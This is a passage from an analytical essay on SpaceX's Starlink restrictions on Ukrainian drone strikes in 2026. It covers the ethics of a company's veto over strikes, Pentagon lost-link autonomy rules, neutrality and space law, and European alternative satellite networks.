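SpaceX's refusal to serve drones inside Russia therefore affects which attacks Ukraine can make there more than whether it can attack at all. Without live video, Ukraine can hit refineries, factories and parked aircraft, but it will struggle to follow a moving train or missile launcher. This is probably much of the reason Kyiv asked in August 2026 for approval to use Starlink on attack drones inside Russia, even though its refinery campaign was already succeeding without it. Approval would let Ukraine hit more targets and let pilots call off a strike at the last moment. It would also give SpaceX a veto over these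 strikes for the first time.

### Do unreliable links push armies towards autonomy?

If a company can disable a weapon by cutting its link, armies have a reason to buy weapons that need no link. A company that meant to restrain violence could therefore end up encouraging machines that kill without supervision. There is little evidence that SpaceX's restrictions have had this effect, because armies have mostly responded by looking for other links.

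On the day the October restrictions began, a source in Ukraine's defence ministry said the ministry was checking and using backup communication channels, according to NV's *Ukraine's Defense Ministry contacts U.S., SpaceX and NATO partners over Starlink restrictions* (2026). Units cancelled flights or flew more slowly. To keep a person connected to the weapon, the SBU likewise added more links to its naval drones after the failed raid of September 2022, and Russia looked for substitute links when it lost Starlink in February 2026.

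Jamming has led to drones that use a different link, such as optical fibre, and to drones that guide themselves over the last stretch without one. The V2U depends on a link even less, if the reports about it are right. It was reportedly first used in February 2025, a year before SpaceX disconnected Russia's terminals, so the disconnection cannot have prompted its development.

Several differences between jammers and providers could explain this. Jamming is constant, so an army can plan a two-year development programme around it, whereas SpaceX's October restrictions lasted ten days. Unlike with Russian jamming, Ukraine could also complain about the restrictions to Musk, the White House and the governments that pay the bills, and it got the speeds back. The targets matter too, because satellite-guided drones often chase lorries on open roads, where software has the most trouble telling military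 vehicles from civilian ones.

Armies also had strong reasons to want autonomy before any of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that autonomous weapons would let forces operate where communications are poor or absent. In 2012, ten years before anyone put a Starlink terminal on a Ukrainian drone, the Pentagon wrote a rule for drones that lose contact. If final-phase guidance really cuts the number of drones needed from 15 to two, an army facing jammers will buy that guidance whether or not it trusts SpaceX.

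Three or four months of renewed restrictions might still change this assessment. A Ukrainian order for middle-strike drones that required final-phase guidance, and cited the Starshield limits as the reason, would be much better evidence than the general argument. However, a case clearly caused by the limits would be hard to find, because a drone that can finish an attack despite jamming can also finish it after SpaceX cuts the link. Each improvement engineers make against Russian jammers therefore also weakens SpaceX's power to stop a strike, even if they don't have the company in mind.

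### The American rule for a lost link

The best-known written policy on this question is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It applies to the US Department of Defense and does not bind Ukraine or SpaceX, but it defines the terms used in much of the debate.

The original 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* contained an explicit rule for lost communications. The rule covered semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, when they were mounted on or built into unmanned craft. Designers had to ensure that if communications became poor or failed, such a weapon would not select and attack a new target by itself. It could continue to a target that an authorised operator had already selected.

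The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaces that sentence with a more general rule. A weapon must complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or "obtain additional operator input before continuing". In that case, a drone that has lost its link must end the attack because it cannot obtain any input.

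Under the general rule, a drone must abandon an attack that no longer matches its operator's intentions. Losing its link does not by itself require it to stop. If a pilot has marked an ammunition lorry and the connection then fails, the drone may continue the attack under the 2023 text, as it could under the 2012 one. It must abandon the attack if the lorry leaves the area the pilot had in mind.

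Although the explicit sentence was dropped, the directive still requires a special review by senior officials for a drone designed to look for its own target after losing its link. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously, and such a drone has one. Three senior officials would have to approve it before formal development and three before it entered service, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version was not an absolute ban either, because it sent weapons that broke its lost-link rule to a senior review.

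Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the 2023 version did not radically change the 2012 policy, and a Pentagon official quoted by the Department of Defense called it a clarification. That seems broadly right for drones that are meant to hunt alone, but the change matters more for accidents. A drone might lose sight of the lorry it was following and lock onto a similar one. The 2012 policy explicitly required designers to prevent this after a communications failure, while the 2023 version covers it only through general duties to test weapons and reduce unintended attacks.

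Human Rights Watch was more worried that the Pentagon had deleted several references to "control", including one about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. The 2023 text still requires protection against such parties interfering with a weapon, and it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. It does not discuss a supplier that slows the connection under its own terms of service. Whether that supplier counts as an unauthorised party would depend on the contract.

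The directive also defines what counts as a chosen target. An operator can select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of target is too broad. A drone sent after a particular convoy is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent after any fuel lorry on the road to Melitopol is autonomous, even if an officer wrote the instruction. A drone flying to a refinery's coordinates would normally be semi-autonomous, but one that starts looking for a lorry five minutes after losing its link may be autonomous.

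The Congressional Research Service points out that US policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. That policy may already be changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and required it to review the text every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. No revised version seems to be public. The Pentagon has to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, so their members may know more.

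The same memorandum requires the government to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system American forces depend on unless it has federal approval. A satellite link is not obviously an AI system, and the memorandum protects American troops rather than Ukrainian ones. But it shows that the US government regards a supplier's power to switch off a weapon as a danger when its own forces are the customer.

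### The UN decision to draft rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, but they have never agreed on a definition. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that they decided in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to begin drafting rules. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

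Human Rights Watch and many governments want a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control". The drafters will have to decide what a person must still be able to do after launch. If human control only means choosing the target, the rule would allow a drone that flies to a refinery without a link, and one that carries on to a marked lorry after SpaceX cuts its connection. If control includes being able to call off the attack until shortly before impact, the rule would prohibit both, along with many missiles that armies have used for decades. If the rule required a working link, every lawful strike would depend on the company providing it.

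## Should a company be able to stop a strike?

In Cosmos' *Elon Musk's satellites buck convention*, the law professor Melissa de Zwart calls Musk's refusal to connect the naval drones off Crimea "the sort of commercial decision that anyone is entitled to make", because a company can choose where it supplies its services. The economist Krugman (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of the October speed cap in *It's Time to Take Starlink Away from Elon Musk*, arguing that no private individual should make national security policy or even be able to.

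De Zwart and Krugman disagree less than they seem to, because De Zwart was describing what the law lets a company do, while Krugman was arguing about who ought to have the power. A country can be foolish to leave a decision to a company even if the company has the legal right to make it.

### The case for letting a company refuse

The simplest argument for letting a company stop a strike is that nobody should have to help kill people. A pacifist may refuse to make artillery shells, and it would be odd to lose that right by owning a factory. Musk gave a similar reason for refusing the Crimea request. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *When a CEO Plays President* quotes him telling his biographer, "We did not want to be a part of that."

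But SpaceX sells satellites to the Pentagon, and Shotwell said in 2023 that the Ukrainian military's use of Starlink for communications was "OK", so it is not a pacifist company. An officer who orders an artillery strike over Starlink can kill as many people as a drone pilot. SpaceX's objection is therefore to being too directly involved in killing, which many people would understand. That objection could justify refusing to connect strike drones, but not slowing down interceptors, which destroy aircraft with nobody on board.

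Conscience is also a better reason for refusing a service than for cutting it off midway. A surgeon may decline to perform an operation but may not leave halfway through. CEPA's *Should Elon Musk Decide Who Wins Wars?* argues that the effect is the same whether Musk shut Starlink off near Crimea or never enabled it. That is true for boats already at sea, but planners who hear of a refusal before launch can still change their plans.

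Musk's other reason was fear of escalation. If a raid might start a nuclear war, it endangers everyone, which is a good reason for someone to be able to stop it. But it is better to give that power to a government with intelligence services than to a businessman who has been talking to the Russian ambassador. The Bulwark's *Elon Musk's Ukraine Delusions* concluded that the nuclear threats were only propaganda and that Musk had fallen for them. This was easier to say a year later, and some American officials had shared his fear at the time. A more lasting problem is that if Moscow can stop an attack by frightening one executive, it has a reason to frighten him again.

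A company could also act as an outside check on an army that makes mistakes or commits crimes. America's Future's *Elon Musk's Refusal to Advance War Raises Questions Around Private Tech* praises Musk's handling of the Crimea decision but warns that large technology companies may hold an effective veto over what voters want. The value of this check depends on whether the company can tell wrongful strikes from legitimate ones, and SpaceX mostly can't. Suppose two of every 100 strikes are wrongful. A speed cap that stopped half of all strikes, regardless of target, would on average prevent one wrongful strike and 49 legitimate ones. The cap would do more good than harm only if a wrongful strike were more than 49 times as harmful as a legitimate one is useful.

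A more practical argument is that companies may not help at all if they can never stop helping. SpaceX sent terminals to Ukraine in 2022 when no contract required it to, and Musk wrote in October 2026 that it had done more to defend Ukraine than any other private company, as Silverman reports. If giving a country free internet service created a permanent duty to support all its military operations, the next company might not send any equipment. This is a good argument for letting a company set limits at the start, but a much weaker one for letting it add limits once an army depends on the service.

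### The case against

Hot Air's *Who Controls the Kill Switch?* (2026) complains that Musk, a private citizen with "no accountability to any electorate", was governing the connections of an army at war. The article wrongly places the whitelist before the Crimea raid, but the complaint doesn't depend on that. Ian Bremmer calls the wider condition "technopolar", meaning that technology companies hold powers that used to belong to states. On GZERO Media, he noted that a technology company, rather than the United States or NATO, was making a core decision about Ukraine's ability to defend itself. He nevertheless thought that Ukraine's criticism of Musk was unfair.

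Krugman argues that although Musk's company owns Starlink, property rights have never included a right to act against the national interest, which elected representatives should define. He imagines Lockheed Martin cutting off spare parts and munitions for Taiwan's F-16 fighters as part of a business deal with China. He argues that the US government would demand that the company reverse its decision, and would take temporary control if it refused. His precedent is Montgomery Ward, a retailer and manufacturer whose chairman defied the government's labour settlements during the Second World War. In April 1944, President Roosevelt sent troops to seize its main plant in Chicago, and they carried the chairman out of his office.

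The Lockheed comparison fits 2026 better than 2022. When Musk refused the Crimea request, he had no military contract (Fortune, 2023) and was providing terminals for free. His refusal was more like declining to give Taiwan a new weapon than grounding aircraft it had already bought. The Montgomery Ward case is also an imperfect precedent, because its chairman defied the government, whereas Musk said he would have obeyed an order from President Biden but never received one. Seizing a company is also legally risky. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

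A company also has no general duty to explain its decisions. A minister can question a general who calls off an attack, and a parliament can question the minister. In November, SpaceX told the public that nothing had changed and told Ukraine that there was a technical issue. Without knowing the reason, Ukraine could not comply. If SpaceX had said that it objected to one kind of strike, Ukraine might have given up those strikes to keep its interceptors flying at full speed.

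Musk's other interests could also influence his decisions. SpaceX earns a great deal from the US government, so it has a reason to please whichever administration is in power, and Musk had publicly sided with Trump against Zelenskyy. Krugman also points to Musk's support for the AfD, a German far-right party. These ties don't prove that Musk slowed the drones for political or commercial reasons, but a judge with similar ties to a case would have to step aside, even if he was fair-minded.

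The last objection is that SpaceX has too much power over one side's survival, and Musk himself supplied the best evidence for it. He wrote on 24 October that if Starlink were turned off, "the Ukrainian front line would collapse immediately", though he added that this was not a threat, as Silverman reports. He was probably exaggerating, since many Ukrainian drones fly by radio or optical fibre, and Russia's front did not collapse when its troops lost Starlink in February. But the closer he is to being right, the less his veto resembles an ordinary business decision, because turning away an army with no equal alternative may decide a battle, while a customer with other suppliers would only be inconvenienced.

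Kotval, in *Starlink*, drew the moderate conclusion that the United States and its partners, including Ukraine, should have had a say in the Crimea decision because it was so grave. She added that the American and Polish governments had helped pay for the service. This is the weaker part of her argument, because buying terminals for use in Ukrainian-held territory does not pay for coverage in Crimea.

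### What a legitimate veto would look like

These arguments suggest four conditions under which a company's veto would be a fair check on an army. Commanders should know the rule in advance, so that they can plan around it and the company cannot invent one to suit the case. The veto should stop only the objectionable strike. Someone other than the decision-maker should be able to review the decision in time to affect the operation. Whoever holds the veto should be independent of both the army it checks and that army's enemy.

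| Condition | Crimea refusal, 2022 | Block on Russian terminals, February 2026 | Speed caps on Ukraine, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | No. The crews found the boundary at sea | Yes. Ukraine adopted the whitelist two days before the mass disconnection | No. Crews discovered the October cap in flight, and SpaceX published no rule in November |
| Specific to an act | Partly. Musk refused one raid, but the boundary stopped every user beyond it | No. Command posts lost service along with drones | No. The October cap slowed interceptors and strike drones alike; the November one was narrower |
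| Open to review | No. Ukraine could appeal only to Musk | Partly. Ukrainian users could still register, but Russian users had no appeal | No formal appeal. Political pressure may have ended the October cap |
| Independent | Yes of Ukraine; less clearly of Russia, whose ambassador had warned Musk | Yes of Russia; no of Ukraine, which asked for the block | Yes of Ukraine; doubtful of the White House, which was pressing Kyiv |

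None of the three meets all four conditions. The October cap does worst in the table, and it would do badly whether Musk or the White House had ordered it.

The February block comes out best of these cases, but it also needed the least justification. Russian troops were using smuggled terminals that SpaceX had never agreed to serve. A company needs much less reason to disconnect an unauthorised user than to disconnect a customer, so the block is poor evidence that companies can be trusted to restrain armies.

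SpaceX's decision about Crimea was its most specific because Ukraine's request made the target obvious. Normally, SpaceX would have to ask for flight plans or video to be that precise. A company that wants a veto because it objects to taking part in war would therefore have to become more involved to use that veto precisely.

A company could reduce this problem by judging units on their past strikes instead of judging each strike in advance. The Global Network Initiative's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place?* argues that technology companies in wartime should follow existing international law rather than simply choose a side. SpaceX could publish a rule that it will suspend a unit's accounts after credible evidence that the unit has deliberately attacked civilians, and let an outside panel hear appeals. This rule would have given SpaceX no reason to refuse the raid on Sevastopol, since warships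 are lawful targets. It could have applied to Rubicon, the Russian unit that filmed its own strike on a bus, if Rubicon had been a legitimate customer. The rule would not protect the first victims, and an army could get around it by moving its terminals to another unit.

The same argument has arisen over artificial intelligence. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that Pentagon contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, according to Lawfare. The AI developer Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", according to Slashdot's *Pentagon Formally Designates Anthropic a Supply-Chain Risk*. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Anthropic's models but could not punish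 the company for refusing (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). George Landrith, who wanted the Pentagon to cancel the contract, asked in the Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* whether people who applauded Anthropic would also applaud Musk for drawing red lines in Ukraine. They could consistently say no, because Anthropic said it had never objected to particular operations or limited its technology "in an ad hoc manner", according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic and the DoW*. The Pentagon also knew the disputed limits and could buy from someone else, whereas Ukrainian crews discovered theirs in flight and had no equal substitute. Landrith's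 worry still has some force, because *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) points out that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service can narrow the decisions open to an army.

### When a government acts through the company

Silverman reports that on 18 October Zelenskyy said the US government had given the instruction to slow the drones and SpaceX had carried it out. Musk has likewise attributed the limits on Starshield to the government. If they are right, the October cap was a government veto rather than a moral decision by SpaceX.

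Governments that supply weapons often restrict their use. For much of the war, the United States did not let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia. Few people doubted its right to set that condition, even if they thought it unwise, and voters knew whose policy it was. In October 2026, by contrast, the administration and SpaceX could each blame the other.

Even when a government controls a satellite service, the company can still veto a strike. A drone on Starshield, for example, needs the consent of both the US government and SpaceX. Washington can remove SpaceX's veto only by requiring the company to provide the service. After the Crimea story broke, US Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said planners were reconsidering what future contracts needed to spell out in case a company refused to help in a war, Fortune reported. Ukraine's contracts are secret, so outsiders cannot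 tell whether they contained such a clause by October 2026.

The Bulwark went further, urging President Biden to consider nationalising Starlink if Musk had acted in Crimea without American permission. Meyerson (2026), in *SpaceX Is a De Facto Government Agency. It Should Be Nationalized*, blames the government's habit of contracting out work it used to do itself. Nationalisation would remove Musk's veto but leave the president's. If Reuters' sources are right about the White House, a nationalised Starlink would still have slowed Ukraine's drones.

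Krugman considers the possibility that Trump quietly asked for the cap, but taking Starlink away from Musk helps Ukraine only if Musk was acting alone. One benefit in either case would be that Congress would know whom to question.

The company has the most freedom when the government says nothing. In September 2022, Musk and American officials each seem to have left the decision to the other, so SpaceX's existing coverage map determined the outcome.

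### Neutral states and communications companies

The law of neutrality governs how countries outside a war must treat those fighting it. A neutral state may not supply either side with warships, ammunition or other war material (Tang, 2026), but it does not have to stop private arms exports under Article 7 of the fifth Hague Convention of 1907. Under Article 8, it also does not have to "forbid or restrict" either side's use of telegraph cables, telephone cables or wireless equipment, whether the state or a company owns them.

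Tara Brown, who teaches at the US Naval War College, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Risk of Commercial Actors in Outer Space* (2022) that Article 8 covers satellite internet too. She accepts that the 15,000 terminals then in Ukraine could count as war material because they directly affected military operations, but she thinks the exemption for communications still protects the United States.

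Brown wrote in July 2022, two months before the raid on Sevastopol. Article 8 fits a call between two headquarters better than it fits a satellite dish on an explosive drone, where the connection is used to steer the weapon. The text makes no exception for that use, but its drafters probably did not consider it.

Article 9 is more of a problem for SpaceX. It requires a neutral state that restricts communications to apply the restriction impartially to both sides and to ensure that private owners do the same. On a strict reading, SpaceX broke this rule in February 2026 when it disconnected Russia's terminals at Ukraine's request. SpaceX could reply that it had never offered Russia the service, so it was enforcing its sales policy rather than restricting a permitted use.

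The United States has a broader defence, called qualified neutrality, which lets a neutral state favour the victim of aggression. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual accepts it. Normally the UN Security Council would identify the aggressor, but Russia vetoed the resolution condemning its invasion. Brown cites the scholars Michael Schmitt and Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, who argue that the doctrine still makes sense when the aggressor is otherwise clear. Tang notes the objection that the doctrine may be a politically expedient way for states to excuse breaches of neutrality on moral grounds.

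Ukraine could not easily use Article 9 against the speed caps. Even with its drones limited to 160 km/h, Ukraine had better service than Russia, which officially had none. The caps reduced Ukraine's advantage. Ukraine's complaint is that an ally or a supplier let it down, and neutrality law offers little help with that.

### Who answers for what SpaceX does in orbit

A state is not usually responsible for what a private company does. The main exception is when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. This exception is in Article 8 of the articles on state responsibility, written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The International Court of Justice has set a high standard for it, known as "effective control".

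The rule is stricter in space. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", including those of private companies, and must authorise and continually supervise these companies. Brown explains that this was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States, which wanted to let them in.

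The treaty does not define "national activities". The widest reading covers everything a country's citizens and companies do in space. A second covers only activities for which the country counts as the launching state, but Brown rejects it because the treaty deals with launches in a separate article. A third covers activities within the country's jurisdiction, which it has the legal means to control. Brown's own view lies between the first and the third. Since Starlink could not operate without American authorisation, she concludes that the United States is responsible for its service to Ukraine, even if nobody in Washington asked for it. De Zwart similarly says that Musk is not a rogue actor in international law, because the United States licenses Starlink.

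It is less certain that a speed cap counts as an activity in space. Someone at SpaceX presumably changes a setting on a computer on the ground, and the satellites then stop carrying certain traffic. Santos (2026), in *Starshield Ukraine*, warns that applying Article VI to restrictions made through ground infrastructure needs careful assessment. If the article does apply, ignorance is a poor excuse. Krugman quotes Rubio as saying of the October cap that "there was no foreknowledge", but a government with a duty of continuing supervision is supposed to know roughly what its companies are doing. (That duty concerns compliance with international law, so it probably doesn't require an official to approve every speed limit.)

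Under Article 2 of the Commission's articles, a state's act is wrongful only if it breaks an international obligation, and Santos does not think the disruption alone shows a breach. Article VI doesn't entitle Ukraine to satellite service, and an annex to the 2024 security agreement between the United States and Ukraine expressly creates no legal rights or obligations. If a White House order leaked, it would settle who slowed the drones, but it probably wouldn't give Ukraine a case against the United States.

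Musk's fear of complicity raises the separate legal question of whether Starlink could make the United States a party to the war. Brown thought not, arguing that general internet service showed no intention to contribute to a particular attack and, because it ran continuously, had no immediate connection to any one strike. But Just Security's *The Outer Space Treaty and Promoting Responsible Use of Space* called the risk "more than theoretical" when armies use such services to direct fire or select targets.

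The Crimea request had both features that Brown found missing, because SpaceX would have been switching on coverage for a known attack that was already under way. Musk's fear therefore had a stronger legal basis than his critics usually acknowledge. It was still a fairly weak reason to refuse, because the United States did not control SpaceX's decision, and American intelligence had already helped Ukraine sink the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet without bringing the United States into the war.

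### When a satellite or terminal becomes a lawful target

In October 2022 Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian diplomat, warned a UN committee that commercial satellites helping Ukraine, which he called "quasi-civilian", could become legitimate targets for retaliation. Just before the invasion, Russia had launched a cyberattack on Viasat, an American satellite company that served Ukraine, according to *How Silicon Valley's Satellites Can Be Targeted* (2025).

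Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time. All other objects are civilian, and the laws of war have no "quasi-civilian" category. Neither an American company's ownership of a satellite nor Russia's wish to retaliate affects whether the satellite is a lawful target.

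A terminal on a strike drone easily meets both tests, while the same model on a hospital roof normally fails them. Kotval and de Zwart both think Starlink as a whole has become a valid target. It certainly contributes to Ukraine's military action, but the military advantage of destroying a single satellite is much less clear. In mid-2022 Starlink had about 2,400 satellites, so shooting one down would have removed roughly 0.04% of the network, and others would have passed over Ukraine within minutes.

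Russia would have to destroy a great many satellites to make a difference, and it would also have to comply with the rule of proportionality, which makes an attack unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Households, ships and hospitals in many countries use the same satellites, and debris could damage other spacecraft. A cyberattack makes no debris but can spread beyond its target. Jamming terminals near the front does far less harm to civilians and is easier to justify. Any attack on American satellites would also raise the question of whether Russia had used force against the United States.

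Musk's distinction between offensive and defensive use makes no difference here, because Article 49 of the same protocol defines an "attack" as an act of violence against the enemy, whether in offence or in defence. A satellite that guides an interceptor towards a Russian drone also contributes to military action. Serving only interceptor drones would therefore not make SpaceX's satellites civilian objects, though it might give Russia less reason to strike them.

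## Whether other networks can spread or replace the control

European governments were looking for a substitute for Starlink long before SpaceX slowed Ukraine's drones in October 2026. In February 2025 the United States was pressing Ukraine for a share of its critical minerals, and Zelenskyy had turned down the first proposal. Shalal and Roulette's *US could cut Ukraine’s access to Starlink internet services over minerals* cites three people familiar with the talks who said American negotiators then raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink. One of them, who had heard about a later meeting between Zelenskyy and the US envoy Keith Kellogg, said the Americans had warned of an imminent shutoff unless Ukraine agreed to a deal.

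Musk denied the claim, according to Worldcrunch. In March he quarrelled online with Sikorski, Poland's foreign minister, whose government pays for many of Ukraine's terminals. According to Notes from Poland (2025), Musk called him "small man" and told him there was "no substitute for Starlink". Musk also promised never to use the service "as a bargaining chip", and Rubio said nobody had threatened to cut Ukraine off.

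Musk could speak only for SpaceX, so his denial doesn't rule out a threat by American negotiators. Rubio's denial covers the negotiators too, and it contradicts Reuters' sources. Ukraine signed a minerals agreement at the end of April and kept its Starlink connection, so nobody found out whether Washington would have cut it.

The European Union opened talks with the satellite operators SES, Hisdesat, Viasat and Eutelsat, according to Khomenko's *EU Explores Alternatives to Starlink for Ukraine's Defense Communications*. Germany was paying for Eutelsat's service in Ukraine by April 2025 (Reuters' *Germany funds Eutelsat internet in Ukraine as Musk tensions rise*). But Musk's remark about substitutes is still largely true for fast drones.

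### OneWeb

Eutelsat, a French company, owns OneWeb, the only large European network in low orbit. OneWeb has more than 600 satellites, compared with Starlink's 11,000, according to *Ukraine's Starlink woes spur Europe to look for non-Musk alternatives* (Novelly and Demarest, 2026). OneWeb's satellites orbit at about 1,200 km, roughly twice as high as Starlink's. The extra distance adds about nine milliseconds to the round trip. A drone at 160 km/h travels less than half a metre in that time, so the added delay is no obstacle to flying it by hand.

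The main obstacle is the terminal. OneWeb's smallest weighs 9 kg, almost eight times as much as a Starlink Mini, and the network has about a tenth of Starlink's capacity, according to Via Satellite's *Is Europe Moving Fast Enough to Close its Space Defense Gaps?* (2026). The cheapest OneWeb terminal costs over $1,000, according to Via Satellite, but is probably a dish for fixed sites. The most compact costs over $7,000, according to Pultarova and Cheshire, and *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* (Averre, 2026) gives a maximum price of $10,000. A Starlink Mini costs $300 to $500.

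A one-way drone destroys its terminal, so each flight requires buying a new one. If Ukraine launched 100 satellite-guided drones a day, it would use up 36,500 terminals a year. They would cost about $16 million at $450 each and about $256 million at $7,000 each.

Weight and price matter much less for large craft. A 9 kg terminal would take up less than 5% of the 200 kg that an FP-2 can carry. A set of communications equipment for a naval drone cost over $300,000 in early 2024, so another $10,000 would add little. OneWeb could therefore be a realistic second link for naval drones and perhaps for the heaviest strike drones, but not for cheap plywood ones.

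Eutelsat's chief executive, Jean-François Fallacher, said in October 2026 that the service already worked in Ukraine and could be used for drones, Novelly and Demarest report. He was promoting a product, and Eutelsat's share price had just jumped because of Starlink's troubles. When Eutelsat (2026) introduced its portable military terminal in February, it said the device fitted in a standard rucksack and worked without GPS, but did not mention drones. No public test seems to show whether the terminal can stay connected on a drone that banks and dives.

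Even on the ground, a bulky dish endangers its users. Ulf Sandberg, who runs a satellite communications company, said Russian forces needed an hour and a half in 2022 to find a satellite antenna and start firing at it, and that the time had "apparently" fallen to about four minutes (Reim, in *Why Finding A Backup To Starlink In Ukraine Is So Difficult*). A crew that takes five minutes to pack up its dish may not get away in time.

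OneWeb is best suited to command posts, which stay in one place and can hide a larger antenna. In April 2025 Eutelsat's then chief executive hoped to have 5,000 to 10,000 terminals in Ukraine within weeks, according to Techdirt's *Germany, Ukraine Start Ramping Up Use Of European Starlink Alternative* (2025). That would be 5 to 10% as many as the roughly 100,000 Starlink terminals that Ukraine's military held in 2026. They could keep headquarters in contact if the February 2025 threat to cut off Starlink were carried out, which would make the threat less frightening, but they would not give fast drones another link.

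### Who launches the rival's satellites

Eutelsat buys launches from SpaceX. It planned to launch 32 new OneWeb satellites on a SpaceX Falcon 9 from 6 December 2026, according to Satellifacts' *Eutelsat : coup d'envoi du renouvellement de la constellation OneWeb* (2026), and EveryLaunch's *Falcon 9 Block 5 · OneWeb 21* lists the launch for 7 December. SpaceX cannot switch off a OneWeb satellite once it is in orbit, so it cannot cut off a drone that uses one. But it could refuse to launch new satellites, which would stop the network from growing and eventually from replacing old ones.

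OneWeb lost a launch provider in March 2022, when Russia refused to launch 36 OneWeb satellites unless the British government sold its stake in the company and OneWeb guaranteed that no military would use them. OneWeb refused and turned to SpaceX for launches.

Eutelsat wants 1,300 OneWeb satellites in orbit by 2030 (SatNews, *Eutelsat Targets 1,300 OneWeb Satellites in Orbit by 2030*, 2026). That would take about 20 more launches of 32 satellites each, and more if old satellites retire. Europe has its own Ariane 6 rocket, but Averre writes that the European launch industry lags far behind SpaceX in frequency and cost. European rockets also carry satellites for other customers, including 36 that Arianespace launched for Amazon on 24 November (Jewett, *Arianespace Mission Takes Amazon Leo to More than 400 Satellites*, 2026). An American rocket was due to launch a European network's satellites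 two weeks later.

### Networks still under construction

Amazon Leo may become the closest technical match for Starlink. Amazon has announced a terminal that would suit a small drone. It is about 18 cm square, weighs 1 kg and downloads at up to 100 megabits per second. The network has just over 400 satellites, far fewer than Starlink, and Ukraine's military does not appear to be using it. Switching to Leo would free Ukraine from Musk's decisions, but Ukraine would still be subject to the US government's decisions because Amazon is an American company.

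The European Union's planned alternative to Starlink is IRIS², a satellite network for governments and their militaries. In August 2026 the European Commission and a consortium of operators agreed to add 66 satellites, for a total of 348, and to begin launching by 2029, according to ESA's *IRIS² reinforced and accelerated as implementation advances* (2026). The programme costs €15.6 billion (Telecompaper's *EU expands Iris2 constellation to 348 satellites, Hispasat named prime contractor*). An official at the European Defence Agency told Via Satellite that he expected IRIS² to meet the need for drone control, but Ukraine cannot rely on the network until its satellites are launched.

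Until then the EU has GOVSATCOM, which pools satellites its governments already own. In April 2025 a French member of the European Parliament told Euronews (2025) that GOVSATCOM could help replace a missing Starlink signal in Ukraine from June. But in October 2026 the Parliament's liberal group, Renew Europe, was still urging the EU to give Ukraine access (UNN's *ЄС закликали забезпечити європейський сервіс Eutelsat для України після перебоїв зі Starlink* (2026)). Most government communications satellites are also geostationary, and their half-second delay makes them poorly suited to steering drones.

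Several countries are planning their own low-orbit networks. Germany wants a military one with more than 100 satellites. Canada has backed Telesat's Lightspeed network with a CA$2.3 billion contract, and Telesat is ready to share the network with Ukraine, according to *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026).

Ukraine and its partners plan a network of 245 satellites called UASAT LEO. A separate Ukrainian-Danish project put its first test satellite, OBRIA NANO, into orbit on 1 October, again on a Falcon 9. The Finnish companies ICEYE and Nokia also agreed with Ukraine's defence ministry to explore a network, and expect to launch the first satellites of their wider programme in 2028. *Iceye and Nokia Look to Develop Satcom Capability for Ukraine* (Jewett, 2026) describes that agreement as a letter of intent, which normally does not commit anyone to build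 anything.

### Links without satellites

An army can also extend its own radio links by putting a relay on a drone or a tethered balloon. By the horizon formula, a relay 1,000 metres up has a line of sight of about 114 km to the ground and about 139 km to a drone flying at 50 metres. If the relay stays 20 km behind the front, it could in principle guide a drone to a target almost 120 km beyond the front, which covers much of the range of middle strikes. But the signal weakens with distance, and Russian jammers are closer to the drone than the relay is. Shooting down one relay would also cut the link to every drone that depends on it.

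Pultarova and Cheshire describe Russia's attempt to put 5G equipment on Barrazh-1, a balloon that flies about 20 km up. From that height the horizon is about 500 km away, but the prevailing wind over eastern Europe would carry the balloon back into Russia. Iurii Vysoven, whose Ukrainian company makes tethered balloons, expects such craft to manage only short operations. He sells a competing product, which may color his view, but the wind is a real problem.

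Mesh radio gets less reliable with every relay. If a strike needs a chain of five relays and each has a 90% chance of staying in contact, the whole chain stays connected only 59% of the time. Spare drones can provide other routes for the signal, but they add to the cost. Drones controlled through fibre-optic cable can fly only a few tens of kilometres, because they have to carry the spool.

With any of these links, the army controls the connection, and no company can impose a speed cap. But the enemy has more ways to break these links than it has with Starlink.

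| Link | Satellites in orbit | Terminal | Capacity | Fitness for a moving drone | Available to Ukraine | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
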